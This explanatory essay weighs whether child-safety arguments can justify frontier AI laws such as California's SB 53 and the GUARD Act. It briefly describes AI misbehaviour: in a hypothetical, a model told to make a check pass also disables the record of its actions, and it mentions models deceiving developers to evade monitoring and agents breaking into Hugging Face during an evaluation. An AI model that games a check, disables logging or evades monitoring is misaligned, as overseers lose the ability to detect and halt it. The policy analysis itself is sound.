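# Can child-safety and consumer-protection arguments justify frontier AI rules made before harm occurs?

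## What child-safety rules and frontier AI rules each require

In 2025 and 2026, American legislatures passed two kinds of law about artificial intelligence (AI). One protects users of AI products, especially children, from sexual content, encouragement to self-harm and chatbots that pass for human. The other applies to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and addresses catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

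Supporters of child-safety rules usually start from an injury. They argue, for example, that companies offering chatbots to children need rules because a child died after talking with one. This is the harm-based frame, and the remedy closest to it is the damages suit, which lawyers call *ex post* because it comes after the harm. Frontier AI rules are mostly *ex ante*, meaning they bind a developer before release, or at least before anyone suffers harm, and their supporters argue from what a model could do. Whether harm-based arguments can support frontier AI rules depends a good deal on what the rules require companies to do and when.

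### From training to conversation

California's frontier law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), can apply as soon as a developer starts training a model. The chatbot laws place no duty on anyone at that stage, because there is no chatbot and no user. During training, a program works through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Under the statute, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total.

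Next, the developer's engineers use the model inside the company to write code or run experiments, sometimes well before the public hears of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage the catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must also send summaries of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The chatbot laws still don't apply, because no child can reach the model.

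The developer then releases the model through an app or through a paid connection that lets other firms build products on it. Both kinds of rule apply at this stage, though they may apply to different companies. SB 53 binds whoever trained the model. California's chatbot laws bind the "operator", whoever makes the chatbot available to a user in the state. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A start-up that rents another company's model and gives it a name and a personality is only an operator, and it may have many duties to children but none under SB 53.

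Most of the chatbot laws' requirements apply once someone starts using the chatbot. They include age checks, reminders that the chatbot is a machine, and referrals to crisis lines. At this stage, the frontier laws mainly require developers to report serious incidents.

### The chatbot deaths and the laws on companions

Much of the American debate stems from two lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after many suicidal conversations with ChatGPT, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life (Fortune, 2025). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, an AI companion service, for wrongful death. Her son had died by suicide after what she describes as an emotionally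 and sexually abusive relationship with one of its chatbots. He was 14, and both families testified before a Senate committee in 2025, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*.

These are allegations, but political material tends to present them as fact. For example, *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release for a later bill named after Raine, says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

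The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, began as a bill that two state senators introduced in January 2025, before Raine's death. Tech.co links the bill's later prominence to his death and to news of internal Meta documents about "romantic" chatbot conversations with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, as well as many video-game characters and voice speakers.

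SB 243 requires operators to notify users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. Operators may let a chatbot talk with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual solicitation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and protocols. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

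California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's special duties toward known minors with a much longer list, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, 2026). One of the new duties makes the contrast between child-safety rules and frontier AI rules less clear. Before an operator offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must carry out and document a risk assessment covering foreseeable physical and financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must report the results of any evaluations, explain its methods, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Operators must also undergo independent audits from 2029, though those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected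 child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Child-safety rules are only loosely "harm-based". The argument for Adam's Law began with a death, but much of the law operates before another one occurs, and even SB 243 requires companies to have a suicide protocol in advance. These duties fit the harm-based label because each addresses a kind of injury that families, doctors or prosecutors say they have already seen.

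The main federal proposal, the U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026), relies more on keeping children out. The Senate bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban minors from AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a sustained personal or emotional relationship. On the day the act took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its holder proved they were an adult. They would also have to verify each new account and periodically re-verify old ones. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. Acceptable proof would include government identification, age information from a bank account or app store that is based on such identification, or another commercially reasonable method.

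The version of the bill that the committee sent to the Senate floor requires age verification only for companion chatbots. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported a broader requirement covering all chatbots. Under the committee's version, all chatbots must disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and they may not pose as licensed professionals. The bill also makes it an offence to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it draws minors into sexual conduct or solicits them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Fines run up to $250,000 per offence, and civil penalties for breaking the age rules run up to the same amount per violation.

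The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously at the end of April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. In August another Senate committee advanced four rival child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. These were expected to clash with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

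### The three state frontier laws

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the cause of the harm as well as its scale. The deaths or damage must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to die would fall outside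 the definition, however clear the evidence. So would one that did the same to sixty teenagers in separate conversations, because the harm must come from a single incident.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details. The statute does not set a test that a model must pass or a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The company writes its own standard, and the state can penalise it for departing from that standard, making misleading statements, or failing to publish or report. Only the Attorney General can bring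 a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

SB 53 also has rules that apply after an incident occurs. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Employees who assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation when they report serious dangers.

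New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed from California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks much as in California. The amendments identify these developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law differs most from California's in its enforcement. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the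 act, can write rules under it, and will share enforcement with the Attorney General.

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two state laws in checking compliance. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance by an independent third party. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) considers the three laws otherwise very similar in scope and substance. Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires transparency reports for new frontier models. The bill the legislature passed set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The act takes effect on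 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only the disclosure and whistleblower duties start then, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. For now, California's is the only one of the three laws whose duties are all in force.

### Testing, securing and controlling a model

Behind the paperwork of these laws lie three precautions, which need examples because none of them looks much like a child-safety measure.

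Capability testing measures whether a model could do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. For example, before release, biologists might try to get a model to guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen, then compare its help with what the beginner could have found through a search engine. The company may add safeguards or delay the release because of the result, even though no one has tried to grow the pathogen or been harmed. The comparison with a search engine matters under SB 53 because the law excludes information already available elsewhere.

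Weight security protects the model itself from theft or tampering. For example, a company might require a second person's approval for transfers, so that an intruder with one employee's password can't copy the weights to an outside server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters or age checks, and could train it further to stop refusing requests. SB 53's weight-security provision covers only unreleased weights.

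Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's instructions in ways they cannot promptly detect or stop. For example, a company might leave a model to repair software overnight. The model is told to make a failing check pass, but it also switches off the program that records its actions. A simple precaution is to keep that record on a machine the model cannot alter, with an alarm that alerts an engineer to halt the job. This danger can arise when a company uses a model internally, with no customers involved.

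### What "justify" can mean

People who argue over whether child-safety concerns "justify" frontier AI rules often mean different things by the word. Sometimes they mean that the concerns are a good reason for the rules. The Raine family's allegations, if true, are a strong reason to require a suicide protocol, but it takes more argument to show that they are a reason to require a second signature on every transfer of model weights.

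"Justify" can also refer to legal authority, which a statute's wording can settle. The GUARD Act would let the U.S. Attorney General write regulations to carry out its rules on AI companions, but those regulations could not "address the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond the act's own terms. Even an Attorney General convinced that poorly secured model weights endanger children could not use the act to make a developer secure them.

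Politicians often take "justified" to mean able to win votes. Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the bill clear its committee. Frontier rules do not need the same kind of witness to win votes. AISMA passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, by MeriTalk's count. Child-safety bills can also fail. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm.

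There are three views on how far the harm-based arguments extend. One is that only demonstrated harms justify AI rules, so frontier duties should wait until someone can show the kind of injury they aim to prevent. A second is that child-safety testing can grow into frontier testing, because a company that already has to look for dangers to children before release can learn to look for larger ones. A third is that frontier precautions need their own justification, because rules about children's conversations were not written to address stolen model weights or a model that escapes control inside a company.

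## The view that only demonstrated harms justify AI rules

People who want AI rules to wait for evidence of harm object to binding a company because of what its model might do, but they do not usually oppose every law about chatbots and suicide. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has pressed this view hard. One of its partners, Martin Casado (2024), called in *Fortune* for AI policy based on "evidence, not existential angst". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, fights frontier bills on similar grounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applies much the same standard to chatbots.

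None of them lays out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The government should restrict what people build or sell only when it has evidence that the activity causes harm.
2. Nobody has such evidence for the catastrophic harms that frontier rules address.
3. If those harms do occur, existing law can deal with them.
4. So AI rules should punish harmful uses and leave the development of models alone.

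Someone could agree that catastrophic harm is unproven and still want frontier rules, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late. The argument against such rules therefore depends as much on the claim that existing law is adequate as on the claim that the harm is unproven.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known official demand for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers of large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which addressed "specific, known risks".

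The rest of his message doesn't fit the harm-only view well. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. Much of his complaint was that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them, so it would have covered a large model doing something trivial and missed a small, specialised one doing something dangerous. He wanted evidence about where the danger lies, which is a weaker demand than evidence that someone has already been harmed.

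When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help with an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). In a California State Senate press release, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses a computing threshold but drops many of SB 1047's requirements.

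### The cost of false alarms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best defence of requiring evidence of harm before making AI rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that the American government, fearing that criminals would use encryption software to hide their messages, restricted its export, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the controls lasted, the public would have lost an enormous amount and hardly noticed, because those services would never have existed.

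In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of frontier rules often answer with an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of a catastrophe by its probability and compares the result with the cost of preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a grounded probability to use. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and poker players can work out the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

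This is a good argument against expensive restrictions but a much weaker one against cheap precautions. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.2%. If the precaution costs $100 million, that chance must be above 20%. A regulator doesn't need a precise probability to treat these cases differently. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some restrictions increase the danger, as they believe limits on open models would, but keeping a tamper-proof record of a model's actions seems unlikely to do so.

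Requiring evidence of harm also excludes evidence of danger, such as a capability test in which a model helps a beginner grow a pathogen. Scholars dispute how much weight such tests deserve. But a rule that counts only injuries gives developers no reason to run these tests and may discourage them from doing so.

### Poor foresight

Supporters of this view see evidence of catastrophic harm as missing, not merely late, partly because they think people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. On an a16z podcast, one speaker called it "kind of a fairy tale" to claim that anyone at the start of the internet could have foreseen how people would use and misuse social media. On this account, lawmakers can work out what to regulate only once the risks emerge. Another speaker added that a law on AI development has to describe the system it covers, and that earlier definitions of AI now look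 silly.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case about one kind of catastrophe, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims that its developers never intended. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected poor measurements, and better ones resolved the uncertainty. They do not call the risk of nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to establish how likely it is.

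"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI that takes its instructions too literally is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because organisations trust a system with important tasks only after it has behaved well in minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. The literal-minded machine in the thought experiments should therefore fail early, before anyone gives it a more important job.

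But the foresight argument also counts against waiting. If nobody could foresee the harms of social media, a policy of waiting guaranteed that they would occur before there were rules to address them, and legislatures are still trying to catch up. Some precautions also don't require a detailed forecast. For example, a company can secure its model weights without knowing who might steal them or why.

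The adoption argument assumes that a system's behaviour in small matters predicts its behaviour in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they treat it as an engineering problem to solve during development and deployment. That may be right, but it requires someone to look for deception before trusting the system. Developers also give models real power long before the models have been shown to be reliable. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe, but it makes the claim of "no evidence" hard to sustain. The asteroid comparison also supports the other side, because astronomers resolved the uncertainty by taking measurements years before the possible impact.

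### Whether existing law is enough

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives a16z's case for relying on general law. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not set up a separate regime for making hammers. Similarly, fraud, civil-rights violations and deceptive trade practices are still illegal when someone uses AI to commit them. Where enforcement is weak, he would rather train prosecutors and help agencies share information than write rules for developers. He points out that Congress did not put regulatory burdens on the internet's basic protocols, and that the law held people responsible for how they used those protocols.

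He also worries that rules meant to restrain big developers may end up protecting them from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and a start-up can't. According to the episode notes for a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging open-source releases and pushing new builders toward Chinese models.

This history leaves out cases where governments regulate how people make things because a defect could kill many people at once. Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, and aircraft manufacturers need certification before their planes carry passengers. The hammer comparison therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much damage one misuse or failure of AI could do.

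General law also works only if there is a defendant who can pay or be punished. A thief who runs stolen weights from abroad may be beyond the reach of any court, and a company that causes $50 billion in damage may be unable to pay for it. In a loss-of-control case, there may be no criminal user. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer liability to advance restrictions, acknowledge that liability has serious limits, including the difficulty of proving what caused the harm.

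The concern about small firms applies more strongly to some laws than to others. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers above its revenue threshold. In *Letter of Opposition*, NetChoice's Bos (2026) makes the small-business argument against a Tennessee bill, SB 2171, though she describes it as applying to "large frontier developers and large chatbot providers". A start-up might still pay higher prices for a rented model, or might worry that a later legislature will lower the threshold, but these are smaller burdens than running a compliance department.

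Another part of Bos's letter undercuts the argument for relying on lawsuits. The Tennessee bill would make companies publish plans for preventing serious harm to children. Bos objects that if a child were then harmed, the plan would show a court what the company knew and promised, so the company would have "effectively written the plaintiff's complaint for them". Her fear of excessive litigation may be reasonable, but anyone who says damages suits make advance rules unnecessary should want injured families to be able to win valid suits, and published plans would help them do so.

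### Where development ends and use begins

Even a16z is open to some government involvement in AI development before harm occurs. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm released in December 2025, suggests that Congress could direct a technical government office to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and "the ability to evade human control". These are among the dangers that SB 53 addresses.

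Still, a16z wants much less from developers than the state frontier laws require. It would have them disclose basic facts about a model, such as who built it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses and its licence terms, and would exempt less powerful models. It proposes testing as a way to learn which rules are proportionate, and says that governments should manage capabilities "based on evidence, not headlines". Testing before setting such rules is defensible, but in proposing it a16z accepts that evidence can come from a test as well as from an injury. Its remaining dispute with supporters of frontier rules is therefore largely over who must do the testing and what should happen after a bad result.

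The line between use and development is blurry. For example, a company may use an unreleased model to work on its own software while it is still developing the model. A law on harmful uses could cover that work, or could miss it because no customer is involved. Perault's examples of criminals and fraudsters leave this unclear.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, like industry groups, oppose licences for AI models and think advance restrictions are a poor fit for AI, but the two camps differ over what to do instead. The two researchers favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. In practice this means paying people who report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials in case someone is building a pathogen. These measures work whether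 an attacker used an American model, a Chinese model or no AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the techniques for building it are well known and that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only months. To contain dangerous capabilities, a government would have to license releases, restrict open models and keep tightening its controls. If a cheaper training method appeared, those controls would fail all at once, and society would be unprepared.

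But Narayanan and Kapoor's list of policies worth adopting "regardless of the future of AI" includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. These measures make up a large part of SB 53. In a later essay, they include auditing among the measures that both camps support, which would cover the main new element of Illinois's law. NetChoice opposes mandatory safety plans as unconstitutional and burdensome, while Narayanan and Kapoor want more information because they are uncertain. A legislator persuaded by them could reject SB 1047 and vote for SB 53.

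They also allow for precaution. They call a government action "extraordinary" to the degree that it restricts people before harm has appeared, burdens companies for what others might do with their tools, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features an action has, the stronger the justification it needs. They place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on this scale.

They acknowledge the weakness of their approach. Resilience includes spreading capable AI widely so that defenders have it, which could make a dangerous system harder to contain if they are wrong about how controllable AI will be. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and preparing to change course, which again depends on someone measuring what the models can do.

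### The same standard applied to child safety

A demand for demonstrated harm supports some child-safety rules, since the harm to children is the best documented. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) says that child suicides, shootings and the radicalisation of young people show a clear need for regulation. She recommends "targeted safeguards that address documented harms", including measures for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

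But she opposes much of what legislatures have proposed, including age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits, and bans on chatbots for all minors. She thinks lawmakers are copying policies that failed to address the risks of social media and cut children off from its benefits. She would have Congress require device operating systems to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once to tell apps that the user is underage. This avoids collecting identity documents from everyone, but it protects only the children whose parents use it, and a teenager in trouble may not have such a parent.

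a16z takes a similar position. It would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent and require suicide protocols, much as SB 243 does, but it warns against blanket prohibitions for older children.

Civil-liberties groups reach some of the same conclusions for other reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has long opposed laws that make people prove their age online, on the grounds that they harm privacy and anonymous speech. It also objects to milder measures. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises a bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would govern teenagers' access to AI through federally prescribed parental controls, calling it a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Ambrose thinks the same bill is flawed but right to emphasise parents.

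Even people who accept that chatbots have harmed children support only rules that address that harm and place little burden on other users. If child-safety arguments cannot justify age checks by this standard, they are very unlikely to justify rules on the security of model weights.

### Proof of harm in free-speech cases

American legislatures generally do not need proof of harm before they regulate. The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that an ordinary economic rule can rest on rational speculation, without data. Rules that restrict speech need more support than that, which helps explain why opponents of AI rules so often describe them as speech rules.

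*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much evidence of harm courts can demand. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the state had defended with studies linking the games to aggression. Because the law restricted speech for its content, it faced strict scrutiny, so the state had to show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than necessary. The studies showed correlation and did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively. California argued that its legislature could predict harm from competing studies, but the Court replied that deference to such predictions belonged in cases about content-neutral laws.

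A law forbidding chatbots to discuss certain subjects with teenagers could conflict with *Brown*, even if several tragic cases supported it, but a law requiring two people to approve a transfer of model weights should not, because it does not restrict what anyone says. *Brown* therefore does not support the harm-only view as a general constitutional rule, and its requirement of causal proof may be a greater obstacle to child-safety law than to the security side of frontier law.

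The courts have moved the other way on age verification. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier standard, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Mike Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt, who dislikes the decision, sees its influence spreading. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. *Paxton* does not settle whether the GUARD Act's age checks for companion chatbots would survive in court, since most conversations with those chatbots are not pornographic, but opponents can no longer assume that a court will block age verification.

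### Risk assessments as compelled speech

The free-speech argument against frontier rules concerns what companies must write and publish. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California probably could not make anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded abortions. Governments have more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services. Bos argues that a safety plan falls outside that category because explaining how a company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk means expressing corporate policy and judgment.

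The closest test so far involved California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which covers online services that children are likely to use. It required companies to assess a new product's risks in writing before offering it, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. Companies then had to make a timed plan to reduce any risk they found before children gained access. NetChoice sued, saying that the law compelled speech and set up a censorship regime.

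In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed that the assessment duty probably violated the First Amendment. California gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and might then receive more material on the subject, but a company could not assess that risk without deciding which of that material is harmful. The judges concluded that the law made companies give opinions on controversial matters and act as censors for the state, and that keeping the reports confidential did not solve this problem. They added that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters, educating families and enforcing existing criminal law.

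Supporters of frontier rules can use the same opinion to answer Bos. The Ninth Circuit said that requiring businesses to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem"; it objected to making them assess children's exposure to disfavoured speech. An experiment can test whether a model helps a novice culture a pathogen more than a search engine does. Choosing an acceptable level of risk involves more opinion, so Bos's objection is stronger there. The court also did not rule on anything like SB 53. Adam's Law could face a harder challenge, since its pre-release assessments must cover severe psychological harm to children. California could respond that those assessments concern what a company's own chatbot does, whereas the 2024 ruling was partly about speech by third parties.

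In the continuing litigation, a district judge blocked the whole Design Code again in March 2025, accepting NetChoice's theory that the definition of covered services depends on their content. NetChoice (2025) defended that theory on appeal. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided on 12 March, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order against the law as a whole. The judges noted that children might also use Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo, regardless of what those services publish, and that NetChoice had not shown how the law would apply across all the businesses it covers.

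The risk-assessment duty is still blocked. California may now enforce the requirement that companies either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The state cannot enforce the limits on using children's data or the ban on manipulative design. The case has gone back to the district court for more evidence on age estimation and a decision on whether the valid parts can take effect without the rest. All of these rulings are preliminary.

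Both sides have claimed success. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, though it seems to count four related data limits separately. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Design Code, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks on that law and on California's restrictions on addictive social media feeds. Her description of the feeds case omits a partial loss for the state. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not require NetChoice's members to hide "like" counts on minors' accounts by default.

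NetChoice won on those five provisions because of vagueness, not free speech. According to Cooley, the Ninth Circuit agreed that companies could not tell in advance what phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" would forbid. Family courts apply the second phrase to one child at a time, after hearing the facts, but the Design Code required companies to predict what would be bad for millions of children. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk numerically, so companies have a clearer idea of what they must look for, even though no frontier model has yet caused a loss on that scale.

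## The view that child-safety testing can grow into frontier testing

Adam's Law requires companies to look for dangers to children before they release a companion chatbot. Some campaigners hope duties like this one will spread. They argue that once a chatbot has to pass a test before children can use it, legislators can add tests for other dangers, such as loss of control and help with building weapons.

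Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this case most openly. He chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. In February 2026 he told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he would start with child safety, a much smaller request, because the subject is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now" (*Evidence*, 2026).

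### From suicide risk to bioweapons

Tegmark wants governments to treat chatbots like medicines. Before offering an AI companion to children, a company would run "some quick clinical trials" and show independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. For example, it might have to show that the chatbot doesn't greatly increase the risk of suicide. He told the committee that once that precedent exists, legislators can add national-security standards. Under those standards, a company could not sell a model that teaches terrorists to make bioweapons, or release one that could overthrow the government.

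Tegmark gave another reason to expect broad tests in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Superintelligence*. A rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would miss a medicine that damaged their kidneys, so drug regulators ask companies to measure all kinds of side effects. He argued that an AI regulator could do the same without defining superintelligence.

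FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told the Canadian committee that it is hard to build up organisations that can evaluate and certify AI systems while no law creates customers for them, and that such a law is daunting to write because AI has so many uses. He suggested child-safety testing as one possible first step. This is probably the most persuasive version of the argument. A state that tests children's chatbots has to decide who may act as a tester, what access companies must give testers and what happens after a bad result, and it could reuse much of that for other tests. The testers themselves would be harder to reuse, because a psychologist who can tell whether a chatbot is worsening a teenager's despair may not be able to judge its advice on growing a virus.

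Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, is mainly concerned with children. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he compares a chatbot to a car seat, which you can't use if it lets the child fly through the window. He thinks that asking what harm a product does, and how to stop it, would also benefit adults. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers safety by design to rules on particular harms because it offers some protection against risks that nobody has thought of yet. She adds that chatbots can manipulate adults as well as children with flattery.

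Transformer, a publication on AI policy, extends this reasoning to weapons and loss of control. Livingstone's own example, a danger to anyone who talks to a chatbot, is much closer to child safety than a pathogen is.

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who testified beside Tegmark, said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a problem for any plan that makes companies prove safety. Drug companies face a similar problem, so they measure how often a medicine harms volunteers, and regulators accept a low enough rate. Perhaps a company could do that for a chatbot's effect on mood, but nobody can let a model overthrow the government in a trial to measure how often it happens. Adding loss of control to a list of standards would therefore require a different kind of test, and Krueger doubts that researchers will have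 one in the foreseeable future.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the comparison with medicines into its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles dated to a meeting in New Orleans that January. The signatories, who agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and, by the institute's count, more than 900 other people and 313 organisations.

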